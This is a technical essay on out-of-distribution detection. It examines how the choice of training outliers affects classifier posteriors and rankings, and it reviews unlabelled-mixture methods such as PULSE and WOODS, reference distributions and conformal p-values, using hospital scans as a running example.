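These theorems require one rate for a whole family of distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes this uniform learnability from a non-uniform version, in which the number of examples needed may vary from one distribution to another. It shows that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. A developer is then guaranteed that some amount of data will be enough, but not that the same amount will be enough for every distribution.

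### Experiments with unseen outliers

The impossibility results allow for worst-case outliers, and real ones may be easier to detect. Outlier Exposure, the 2019 method that made training with outliers popular, trains a classifier to give all classes equal probability on a large and varied set of outlier images. The aim was for the classifier to also be uncertain about outliers it had never seen.

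Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier under Outlier Exposure still depends on $\eta(x)$, the posterior probability that $x$ is ID under the training mixture. Its output for class $y$ is $\eta(x)P(y\mid x)+(1-\eta(x))/K$, where $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of class $y$ among ID images like $x$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Outlier Exposure therefore also depends on which outliers its developers choose.

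Repeating the same training with different outliers shows the size of this effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra output that learned, under BCE, to separate ID images from training outliers. The outliers came from SVHN (house numbers), OpenImages (almost nine million varied photographs) or 80 Million Tiny Images (the source of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images). The table gives the AUROC of the extra output in per cent. The last column gives the AUROC for the confidence of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers.

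| Test outliers | Trained on SVHN | Trained on OpenImages | Trained on Tiny Images | No outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 100.00 | 98.77 | 99.74 | 91.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.19 | 68.34 | 94.75 | 87.83 |
| OpenImages | 48.61 | 99.95 | 91.42 | 83.23 |
| Classrooms | 37.27 | 100.00 | 99.60 | 91.63 |
| Uniform noise | 38.61 | 99.89 | 99.94 | 87.69 |
| Faces | 65.12 | 99.80 | 99.87 | 79.43 |

The network trained on house numbers separated new house numbers from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but it was barely better than chance on CIFAR-100. It was worse than chance on classrooms and uniform noise, which means it tended to rank these outliers as more in-distribution than the CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to how easy the training task was, since a network can recognise house numbers without learning anything about other outliers.

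Training on more varied outliers helped a great deal, but not against every kind of test outlier. The OpenImages network detected classrooms, faces and noise almost perfectly, but it was much worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images than an ordinary classifier's confidence. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, the same method had an AUROC of only 47.82%, although its AUROC for separating OpenImages from CIFAR-100 was 99.93%.

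The strong result on CIFAR-100 after training on Tiny Images is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. CIFAR-100 was drawn from Tiny Images, so the test outliers resembled the training outliers even though Bitterwolf and colleagues removed a subset of CIFAR images from the training set. Tiny Images has since been withdrawn because it contains offensive images.

Varied training outliers also fail to help if an irrelevant detail distinguishes them from the ID images. For example, if developers shrink the outlier images with a different interpolation method than the ID images, a network can separate the two groups by traces of the resizing. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that this leads to perfect training accuracy and no generalisation to other outliers.

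The results were better in an experiment with larger images. The ID data were nine groups of animals from ImageNet, and the training outliers were ImageNet's other classes. The extra output had an AUROC of 97.62% on flowers (compared with 91.65% for an ordinary classifier's confidence), 99.83% on aircraft (compared with 92.67%) and 99.94% on cars (compared with 92.46%).

Combining the extra output with the classifier's confidence makes detection less dependent on the training outliers, but the confidence can account for almost all of the improvement. For the network trained on house numbers, multiplying the ID probability by the largest class probability raised the average AUROC on unseen outliers from 58.47% to 90.18%. The same network's class probabilities alone achieved 90.14%.

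GOEN's head also uses the classifier's uncertainty, and because it has only three inputs, it has far fewer ways to specialise in house numbers than these networks did. But it learns how to weight each score only from house numbers and noise.

### What a varied outlier set guarantees

Mixing several kinds of outlier in training gives some protection that we can calculate. Suppose that a share $w_j$ of the training outliers is of kind $j$, with density $q_j$. Then $q_{\text{train}}(m)\ge w_j\,q_j(m)$ at every $m$. If all deployment outliers are of kind $j$, an ideal head satisfies

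$$\operatorname{logit}\eta_{\text{train}}(m)-\operatorname{logit}\eta_{\text{deploy}}(m)=\log\frac{q_j(m)}{q_{\text{train}}(m)}\le\log\frac{1}{w_j}.$$

With ten equally common kinds of outlier in training, the head's odds that an input is ID can therefore be at most ten times too high when the outliers in use are any one of those kinds or a blend of them. The factor of about 2 found earlier for GOEN is the case $w_j=1/2$, with house numbers as the only outliers in use.

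Suppose half of the training outliers in the normal example have mean 4 and half have mean 1, while all the deployment outliers have mean 1. The head's output at $m=1$ is then 0.55, much closer to the true probability of 0.38 than its earlier output of 0.98.

Adding more kinds of outlier loosens the bound for each kind, since their shares must add up to one. The bound also limits only overestimates of the ID probability. If the deployment contains only one easily recognised kind of outlier, the head may give much too low an ID probability to inputs that resemble the other kinds.

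The head's output is not guaranteed to match the true posterior for kinds of outlier missing from training. Even with the more varied training set, the head outputs 0.994 at $m=-4$, where the true posterior for outliers with mean −4 is 0.0003. Variety helps to the extent that the training outliers cover the kinds met in use. Such coverage is probably why Tiny Images was so effective against CIFAR-100.

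### GOEN without house numbers

Ray tested how much the choice of outliers matters for GOEN by fitting one head on noise alone. He compared it with the earlier version of GOEN, whose network training included CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls the vectors of each class together. Both results come from a single random seed. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs of the earlier version.

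| AUROC on | House numbers and noise | Noise only | Five runs with house numbers and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.9163 | 0.9222 | 0.9233 ± 0.0134 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8955 | 0.8914 | 0.8930 ± 0.0039 |
| Noise | 0.9980 | 0.9997 | 0.9848 ± 0.0213 |
| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9377 | 0.9337 ± 0.0085 |

In Ray's table, the head trained only on noise had a slightly higher AUROC on the house numbers in SVHN than the head that had seen them, and a slightly higher average. But Ray describes both changes as declines. He says the average declined from 0.9366 to 0.9377, and that the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.9163 to 0.8914, which is the noise-only head's result on CIFAR-100. From this mistaken fall he concludes that noise alone can't teach a head to detect such images, which is inconsistent with his table.

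The table doesn't show that noise is the better choice either, because every difference is within the variation between runs or very close to it. The two versions also differ slightly in classification accuracy (0.9340 and 0.9352), so their classifiers aren't identical, and part of any difference may come from the network rather than the head. A fairer test would freeze one network, fit several heads on each set of outliers, and repeat this for several networks.

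As further evidence that the calibration generalises, Ray cites the final GOEN's improvement over the earlier version on CIFAR-100, which was not used for calibration. He gives the improvement as 2.9 percentage points, but his table shows 1.2. More importantly, the two versions differ in CenterLoss and used the same kinds of outliers to fit the head, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of the calibration data. The AUROC of 0.908 on CIFAR-100 does show that GOEN ranks these unseen outliers fairly well.

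Ray also writes that calibration data should represent the outliers in the target environment. This is sound advice if the output is meant to be a probability, though his ablation doesn't support it.

### Why the ranking may survive

A change of outliers does not alter the best ranking of inputs if the density ratios keep the same order. In the normal example, the ideal logit is $8-4m$ for outliers with mean 4 and $0.5-m$ for outliers with mean 1. Both fall as $m$ rises, so a head trained on either group ranks inputs for the other as well as any head using this feature could. When the outlier mean changes from 4 to 1, AUROC drops from 0.998 to 0.760 only because the new outliers are harder to distinguish. However, a head trained on the first group gives badly wrong probabilities when used with the second.

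When the outliers have mean −4, the head almost always scores them as more likely to be in-distribution than actual ID inputs, giving an AUROC of 0.002. So the head ranks new outliers correctly only if they differ from ID inputs in the same direction as the training outliers.

With several features, the weights matter too. Suppose ID inputs have two independent normal features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the deployment outliers have means of 0 and 3. If the training outliers have means of 3 and 0, the ideal head uses only the first feature, and its AUROC in deployment is 0.5. If the training outliers instead have a mean of 2.12 in both features, the ideal head adds the two features together, and its AUROC in deployment is 0.933, compared with a best possible value of 0.983.

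GOEN's three scores suit this second situation because each tends to shift in the same direction for almost any kind of outlier. A head that has learned these directions from noise could therefore rank house numbers well, which would explain Ray's ablation. But to estimate their posterior, the head would also need to learn how common house numbers are at each combination of scores, and it can't learn that from noise.

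One can see both effects in the Tiny Images experiment. Bitterwolf and colleagues also report how many outliers each detector lets through at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. This threshold depends only on ID data, so the 95% stays valid whatever the outliers are. The share of ID images among the accepted inputs does depend on them, and in a balanced mixture we can calculate it:

| Test outliers | AUROC | Outliers accepted | ID share of accepted inputs |
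|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 99.74% | 0.67% | 99.3% |
| Tiny Images (used in training) | 98.77% | 4.57% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.75% | 24.70% | 79.4% |

The detector's AUROC is modestly lower on CIFAR-100 than on the training outliers, but the share of outliers among the inputs it accepts rises from 4.6% to 20.6%. The change is far larger for the OpenImages network. It accepts only 0.04% of OpenImages photographs but 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images, so the ID share of accepted inputs falls from 99.96% to 55%.

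## What can be learned without a sample of the deployment outliers?

Developers rarely have a labelled sample of the outliers seen in deployment, which would let them refit the head on the right mixture. Instead, they can compare ID examples with unlabelled deployment inputs, assume a distribution for the outliers, or limit the false alarm rate without estimating a posterior.

### ID examples against unlabelled inputs

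A hospital collects scans every day without knowing which of them are outliers. Let $f(m)$ be the density of the features among these unlabelled scans. If a share $\pi$ of them is ID, and ID scans look the same as in training, then $f=\pi p+(1-\pi)q$, where $q$ now describes the hospital's own outliers. This is the denominator of Bayes' rule, so

$$\eta_{\text{deploy}}(m)=\frac{\pi\,p(m)}{f(m)}.$$

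The outlier density no longer appears by itself, and nobody has to collect outliers to estimate it. (The EM procedure also used unlabelled inputs, but only to estimate $\pi$, and it took $q$ from the training outliers.)

A head can estimate the ratio $p/f$ if developers label the ID examples 1 and the unlabelled inputs 0, then fit it with BCE on equal numbers of each. The ideal output is $g=p/(p+f)$, so the odds $g/(1-g)$ equal $p/f$, and multiplying these odds by $\pi$ gives the posterior. The unlabelled inputs serve as the outlier set, but a fraction $\pi$ of them are ID, so the ideal $g$ can't exceed $1/(1+\pi)$. If 80% of the scans are ID, this limit is 0.56, and a user who read $g$ as the probability of being ID would conclude that no scan had more than a 56% chance of being ID.

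The ranking needs no such correction. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, start from the identity

$$\frac{f(m)}{p(m)}=\pi+(1-\pi)\,\frac{q(m)}{p(m)}.$$

The left side increases with $q/p$ whenever there are outliers ($\pi < 1$), so the best rule for separating ID examples from unlabelled inputs is also the best rule for separating them from the outliers, at every false alarm rate. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantees hold whatever the outliers are, whereas impossibility results apply to detectors that use no deployment data.

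The method is less accurate when outliers are rare, though. Blanchard and colleagues show that, at a fixed false alarm rate, the excess share of outliers a rule misses equals the excess share of unlabelled inputs it accepts, divided by the proportion of those inputs that are outliers. If 1% of the inputs are outliers, a rule that accepts 0.2 percentage points more of the inputs than necessary misses 20 percentage points more of the outliers.

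Probabilities are also harder to estimate without labels. Suppose the features take a few values, the posterior at one of them is 0.95, and the developers want to estimate it with a standard error of 0.005. They need about 1,900 inputs with that value if the inputs are labelled. Otherwise, they must infer the posterior from how many inputs have that value, which takes about 36,000 of them even if they know $p$ and $\pi$ exactly.

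### Which values of π fit the data?

Unlabelled data alone don't determine $\pi$. Take three distance bands again, with ID inputs in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, outliers in the proportions 0.1, 0.35 and 0.55, and $\pi=0.8$. Someone with unlimited data would learn $p$ and $f$ exactly, but several values of $\pi$ would still fit:

| Distance | $p$ | $f$ | $\eta$ if $\pi=0.5$ | $\eta$ if $\pi=0.8$ (true) | $\eta$ if $\pi=0.833$ |
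|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| middle | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| far | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Each column corresponds to a possible set of outliers. With $\pi=0.5$, for example, the outliers would fall into the bands in the proportions 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. Every value of $\pi$ from 0 to 0.833 fits the data perfectly. The upper limit is the smallest value of $f/p$, which is $0.50/0.60=0.833$ in the near band, because no band can contain more ID inputs than total inputs.

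The true value is below the maximum because some outliers look just like ID inputs. The true outlier distribution can be written as a mixture of one sixth $p$ and five sixths another distribution, whose proportions are 0, 0.36 and 0.64. Counting the ID-like sixth as ID raises $\pi$ from 0.8 to 0.833. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) gives a short proof of the general rule. If two shares $a>b$ both fit the data, the outlier distribution implied by $b$ must contain a fraction $(a-b)/(1-b)$ of ID-like examples. So only one share is possible if we assume that outliers contain no ID-like component.

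Blanchard and colleagues call outliers that satisfy this assumption "proper" novelties. They prove that any unlabelled distribution other than $p$ splits in exactly one way into an ID part and proper novelties, and that this split gives $\pi$ its largest possible value. The assumption is hard to defend for a head with three scores. In the experiment on airplanes, cats and trucks, the network's features for dogs overlap almost entirely with those for cats, so most dogs would count as ID.

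The largest value is still useful, because replacing $\pi$ with it gives an upper bound on the posterior for every input. In the example, the bound is 0.81 for the middle band and 0.44 for the far band. Both are below the 0.95 cutoff, so the hospital's software should send inputs in these bands to a doctor, whatever $\pi$ is. The bound doesn't justify reading the near band automatically, because the posterior there is 0.96 if $\pi=0.8$ but 0.90 if $\pi=0.75$.

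Any accept-or-reject rule gives an upper bound on $\pi$. The share of unlabelled inputs that the rule accepts is at least $\pi$ times the share of ID examples that it accepts, so $\pi$ is at most the first share divided by the second. For the rule that accepts only the near band, this bound is $0.50/0.60$ again. Blanchard and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, so that the bound holds with a stated confidence for every distribution. If the bound with this margin is below 1, we can conclude with that confidence that the unlabelled sample contains outliers.

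They also prove that, if the features are continuous, no procedure can guarantee a lower bound on $\pi$ above zero from a finite sample, because outliers can be arbitrarily hard to tell from ID inputs. This holds even if all outliers are proper. An estimator can converge to the true share as the sample grows, but nobody can guarantee a rate of convergence without further assumptions.

### Methods that use unlabelled mixtures

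Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study the case where the proportions of several known classes change at deployment and one new class appears. The distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same. If all the deployment proportions are known, subtracting the known classes' contributions from the overall distribution of deployment inputs recovers the new class's distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for every class.

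According to Garg and colleagues, the shares can be identified only if there is a region of inputs where the new class never occurs. That condition alone is not sufficient, but the shares can be identified if either each known class also has a part of that region to itself, or the new class doesn't overlap with the known classes at all and no known class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

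Their method, PULSE, works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes.
2. Use its most confident outputs to estimate the relative shares of these classes in the unlabelled data, and resample the ID data to match.
3. Train a second network to separate the resampled ID data from the unlabelled inputs, while estimating the share of the new class.
4. Combine the two networks into one classifier.

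A large network can memorise the ID examples in the unlabelled set and learn to label them as new. To prevent this, PULSE ignores the unlabelled examples with the highest loss in each epoch, and the fraction it ignores is the estimated ID share.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with some classes held out to serve as the new class. The network in the middle row separates ID data from unlabelled data without PULSE's safeguards.

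| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Error in new class's share | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Error in new class's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 67.1% | – | 46.6% | – |
| Plain ID-against-unlabelled network | 47.4% | 0.331 | 45.8% | 0.046 |
| PULSE | 86.1% | 0.008 | 63.4% | 0.078 |

PULSE was much more accurate than the plain network on both image sets, but the plain network had the smaller error in the new class's share on CIFAR-100. This contradicts Garg and colleagues' statement that PULSE beats the alternatives on both measures for every dataset. On photographs of skin diseases, PULSE estimated the new class's share to within 0.043. The new class made up between 22% and 64% of the unlabelled data in these experiments. In a hospital where 1% of scans are outliers, even an error of 0.008 would make the estimate 0.2% or 1.8%.

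PULSE's treatment of high-loss examples also distorts the probabilities when the groups overlap. In the three-band example, with the correct $\pi=0.8$, training would exclude all unlabelled inputs in the near band and almost all in the middle one. The network's ideal outputs would then be 1.00, 0.96 and 0.30 instead of 0.96, 0.77 and 0.42. Garg and colleagues prove that the training rule finds the right classifier in a setting where the two groups don't overlap, and they evaluate accuracy, not calibration.

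*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) applies Blanchard and colleagues' reduction to deep networks. Its method, WOODS, minimises the share of unlabelled inputs that the detector accepts as ID, subject to a cap on false alarms and a minimum accuracy on the ID classes. The cap stops the detector from rejecting everything. Once the detector reaches the cap, it can accept fewer unlabelled inputs only by rejecting more outliers.

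On CIFAR-100, with thresholds that keep 95% of ID images, WOODS accepted 48.10 percentage points fewer outliers than a strong detector trained only on ID data, and 7.36 points fewer than Outlier Exposure. The set-up favours methods that use unlabelled data. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) describes an unlabelled mixture in which 10% of the data are outliers from one dataset, such as SVHN, and the test outliers come from the same dataset. This is the right test for a hospital whose outliers stay the same, but it doesn't show how well the detector rejects a new kind of outlier that appears after training.

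WOODS doesn't output a posterior either. Its theory and experiments use the sigmoid loss, which is the absolute error of a predicted probability, and the ideal output under that loss is either 0 or 1.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tested WOODS on plant disease classification and calls WOODS's assumption about outliers the most realistic of the methods it compares. The unlabelled mixture was still artificial, because it combined held-out plant images with photographs from ImageNet-O. A real collection of field photographs would probably also contain familiar plants in unfamiliar conditions, and the formula $f=\pi p+(1-\pi)q$ would not hold if the developers want to count those plants as ID.

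*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) reports one consequence for a version of WOODS trained on handwritten digits, with an unlabelled mixture of ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. The network classified 97.88% of ordinary digits correctly but only 88.10% of corrupted ones. These figures measure digit classification, but the formula implies a problem for detection too. Corrupted digits are more common in $f$ than in $p$, so $\pi p/f$ treats them as outliers.

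### A reference distribution in place of outliers

If developers have no deployment data, they can choose a distribution for the outliers and draw artificial examples from it. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, give this old heuristic a precise justification. They define an anomaly as an input where the density $h$ of normal data, relative to a known reference distribution $\mu$, is at most a chosen threshold $\rho$.

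Now mix normal data and draws from $\mu$, with a share $s=1/(1+\rho)$ of normal data. The posterior probability that an input is normal is

$$\frac{s\,h(m)}{s\,h(m)+1-s},$$

which is above one half exactly when $h>\rho$. A classifier trained on this mixture therefore finds the anomalous region. Steinwart and colleagues prove that its error rate approaches the lowest possible rate if and only if the region it finds approaches the correct one.

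Developers who use this approach can draw as many outliers from $\mu$ as they want, so they can test the head thoroughly, but only on a mixture they invented. Steinwart and colleagues stress that $\mu$ and $\rho$ together are the model of what an anomaly is. If we use equal proportions of outliers in the three bands and keep $\pi=0.8$, the posteriors are 0.88, 0.78 and 0.55, while the true values are 0.96, 0.77 and 0.42.

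A uniform distribution depends on the scale of the features, so it isn't a neutral choice. Suppose the distance $M$ of ID inputs has density $e^{-M}$. Relative to a uniform distribution of $M$, an input with $M=0.1$ is more typical than one with $M=2$ (0.90 against 0.14). If we record $\log M$ instead, the density of $\log M$ is $Me^{-M}$, and the order reverses (0.09 against 0.27). A posterior for real outliers doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale multiplies $p$ and $q$ by the same factor.

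For images, the uniform distribution is random noise, with each pixel independent of the others. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that for every $\lambda>0$, the ID density $p(x)$ ranks images in the same order as

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+\lambda}.$$

The fraction is the ideal output of a network trained to separate ID images from uniform noise, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise images to ID images. A network with this output therefore ranks images by ID density, as does a perfect generative model that outputs the density directly.

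Earlier studies found that ranking by density detects OOD images relatively poorly, and the lemma may explain why. A network can separate photographs of cats and trucks from random noise without learning how they differ from photographs of dogs. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore argue that we shouldn't expect its output to be very informative about images from other classes, or even about other kinds of nonsensical input. They similarly prove that, for a pair of generative models, the ratio of the two densities ranks images in the same order as a network trained to separate the two datasets. One existing method fits the second model to perturbed ID images, so its reference distribution is much closer to real photographs than noise is.

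GOEN's noise images are the kind of artificial outliers that Steinwart and colleagues justify using. But the lemma doesn't imply that GOEN's head ranks inputs by the density of its three scores, because noise that is uniform over pixels isn't uniform over the scores, and half of the outliers used to train the head are images of house numbers.

Ranking by density can fail if outliers gather where ID inputs are common. Suppose that 90% of outliers fall in the near band and 5% in each of the others, with ID inputs as before. Ranking by ID density then has an AUROC of 0.355, which is worse than chance. If 80% of all inputs are ID, the near band contains 66% of all inputs but only 60% of ID inputs, so we can detect the problem from unlabelled data. Ranking by $p/f$ raises the AUROC to 0.655, the highest value possible using only the bands.

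Unlabelled data have the opposite weakness of giving no guidance if the sample contains no outliers. The two groups then have the same distribution, and in Blanchard and colleagues' experiments the AUROC was close to one half. They suggest adding a small proportion of uniform draws to the unlabelled sample, so that the classifier falls back on the ID density when there are no outliers, while outliers outweigh the uniform draws when there are many. Adding more uniform draws improves the fallback but distorts the result when real outliers are present.

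### Controlling false alarms with ID data alone

Developers who know nothing about the outliers can still limit how often the system flags an ID input. Suppose that they set aside $n$ ID examples that played no part in training the network or the head, and that the head gives them the outputs $u_1,\dots,u_n$. As before, a low output suggests an outlier. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define the conformal p-value of a new input as

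$$r(m)=\frac{1+\#\{i:u_i\le u(m)\}}{n+1}.$$

If the hospital has 999 held-out ID scans and seven of them have outputs no higher than the new scan's, its p-value is $8/1000=0.008$. For a new ID input and any threshold $t$,

$$P\big(r(m)\le t\big)\le t.$$

If the new scan is ID, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 ID scans, so the probability that its output is among the ten lowest is at most 1%. A system that flags inputs with $r\le0.01$ therefore falsely flags at most 1% of ID inputs on average.

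The guarantee requires no assumptions about the outliers or the head's accuracy. It depends only on the order of the outputs, so soft targets, a wrong prior and a fixed network size don't affect it. To apply it to GOEN, Ray would need ID images other than the 5,000 he used to fit the head.

The guarantee averages over possible sets of held-out scans as well as over new scans, but each hospital has only one held-out set. With 999 held-out scans, continuous scores and a threshold of 0.01, the true false alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of hospitals, and a little under half will have a rate above 1%. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once for a chosen fraction of hospitals, such as 95%. This stronger guarantee can reduce the number of outliers the system detects.

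P-values for different inputs are also dependent, because they are computed from the same held-out examples. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that if the batch is three times as large as the held-out set and both are large, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

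### Using labelled outliers without trusting them

Training on outliers that differ from those in deployment can make a posterior wrong, but a conformal p-value remains valid. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, point out that one can train a classifier on ID examples and any available outliers, then use its output as the score. Validity requires only that the held-out ID examples and new ID inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

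A calibration head is such a classifier. It may detect most deployment outliers if they resemble the training outliers, and few or none if they don't. For example, the network trained on OpenImages missed most CIFAR-100 images. The limit on false alarms is the same in either case.

Training on outliers doesn't always help, even when they are representative. Liang and colleagues find that classifiers trained only on ID data can detect more outliers than ones trained on both groups, especially with high-dimensional data and few labelled outliers. Their method fits one model to the ID examples and another to the outliers, and computes a p-value from each. It combines the p-values into a single score, with a new calibration step that keeps the final p-value valid. In tests on image data with 10 to 1,000 labelled outliers, the method often came close to the better of the ID-only and two-group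 classifiers, and sometimes beat both.

The method can also choose among many models without losing its guarantee. Simply trying several detectors and keeping the one that flags the most inputs breaks the guarantee, and Liang and colleagues report that this severely inflates the number of false alarms.

The held-out examples must represent the ID inputs in deployment. If the hospital replaces its scanner, ordinary scans may have lower outputs than before, and the false alarm rate can rise to any level. Detectors without a formal guarantee depend on the same assumption. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three scores from a fixed classifier, using only ID images to put the scores on a common scale and set their weights. It explicitly assumes that these images represent the ID inputs in deployment. Its output is a score for ranking, and the paper does not claim that it is a probability.

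Outliers hidden among the held-out examples have a milder effect, since they make the test flag too few inputs. Suppose that 13 of 999 held-out images are outliers, close to the 1.3% that the recent audit of ImageNet-1K found. Even if the head gave every outlier a lower output than every ID image, the test would flag only 71% of new outliers of the same kind at a threshold of 0.01, because some of the hidden outliers would score lower than the new ones.

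### Why a p-value is not a posterior

A p-value of 0.008 means that at most 0.8% of ID inputs would have a p-value that low, not that the input has a 0.8% chance of being ID. The fraction of flagged inputs that are ID also depends on how common outliers are and how many of them the system flags.

Suppose that 1% of the hospital's scans are outliers, and that the system flags 80% of outliers and 1% of ID scans. Among 10,000 scans:

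| | Scans | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 100 | 80 |
| ID | 9,900 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 179 |

Only 80 of the 179 flagged scans, or 45%, are outliers. At a hospital where 20% of the scans were outliers, about 95% of the scans flagged by the same system would be outliers. A given scan would have the same p-value at both hospitals.

A batch of unlabelled inputs provides some of the missing information. Even if all 10,000 scans were ID, the system would flag only about 100 at a threshold of 0.01. It flagged 179, so the share of ID scans among those flagged should be at most about $100/179=56\%$, close to the true 55%. This bound is $\pi p/f$ applied to all flagged scans together instead of to a single feature value, with $\pi$ set to its maximum of 1. It is close here because almost all scans are ID.

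The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, uses this calculation to choose the threshold. If the hospital wants at most 10% of flagged scans to be ID on average, the procedure picks the largest threshold at which the estimated share is no higher than 10%. If the system still caught 80 outliers at this stricter threshold of about 0.0009, it would flag about 89 scans. A threshold that low requires more than 1,100 held-out ID scans, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ held-out scans is $1/(n+1)$. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure's guarantee still holds for conformal p-values, even though they are dependent.

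The guarantee applies to the flagged scans as a group, averaged over repeated batches and held-out sets. A scan just below the threshold is usually more likely to be ID than one far below it, but the procedure doesn't assign a probability to either scan. It also gives no limit on how many outliers remain among the scans that the software reads automatically.
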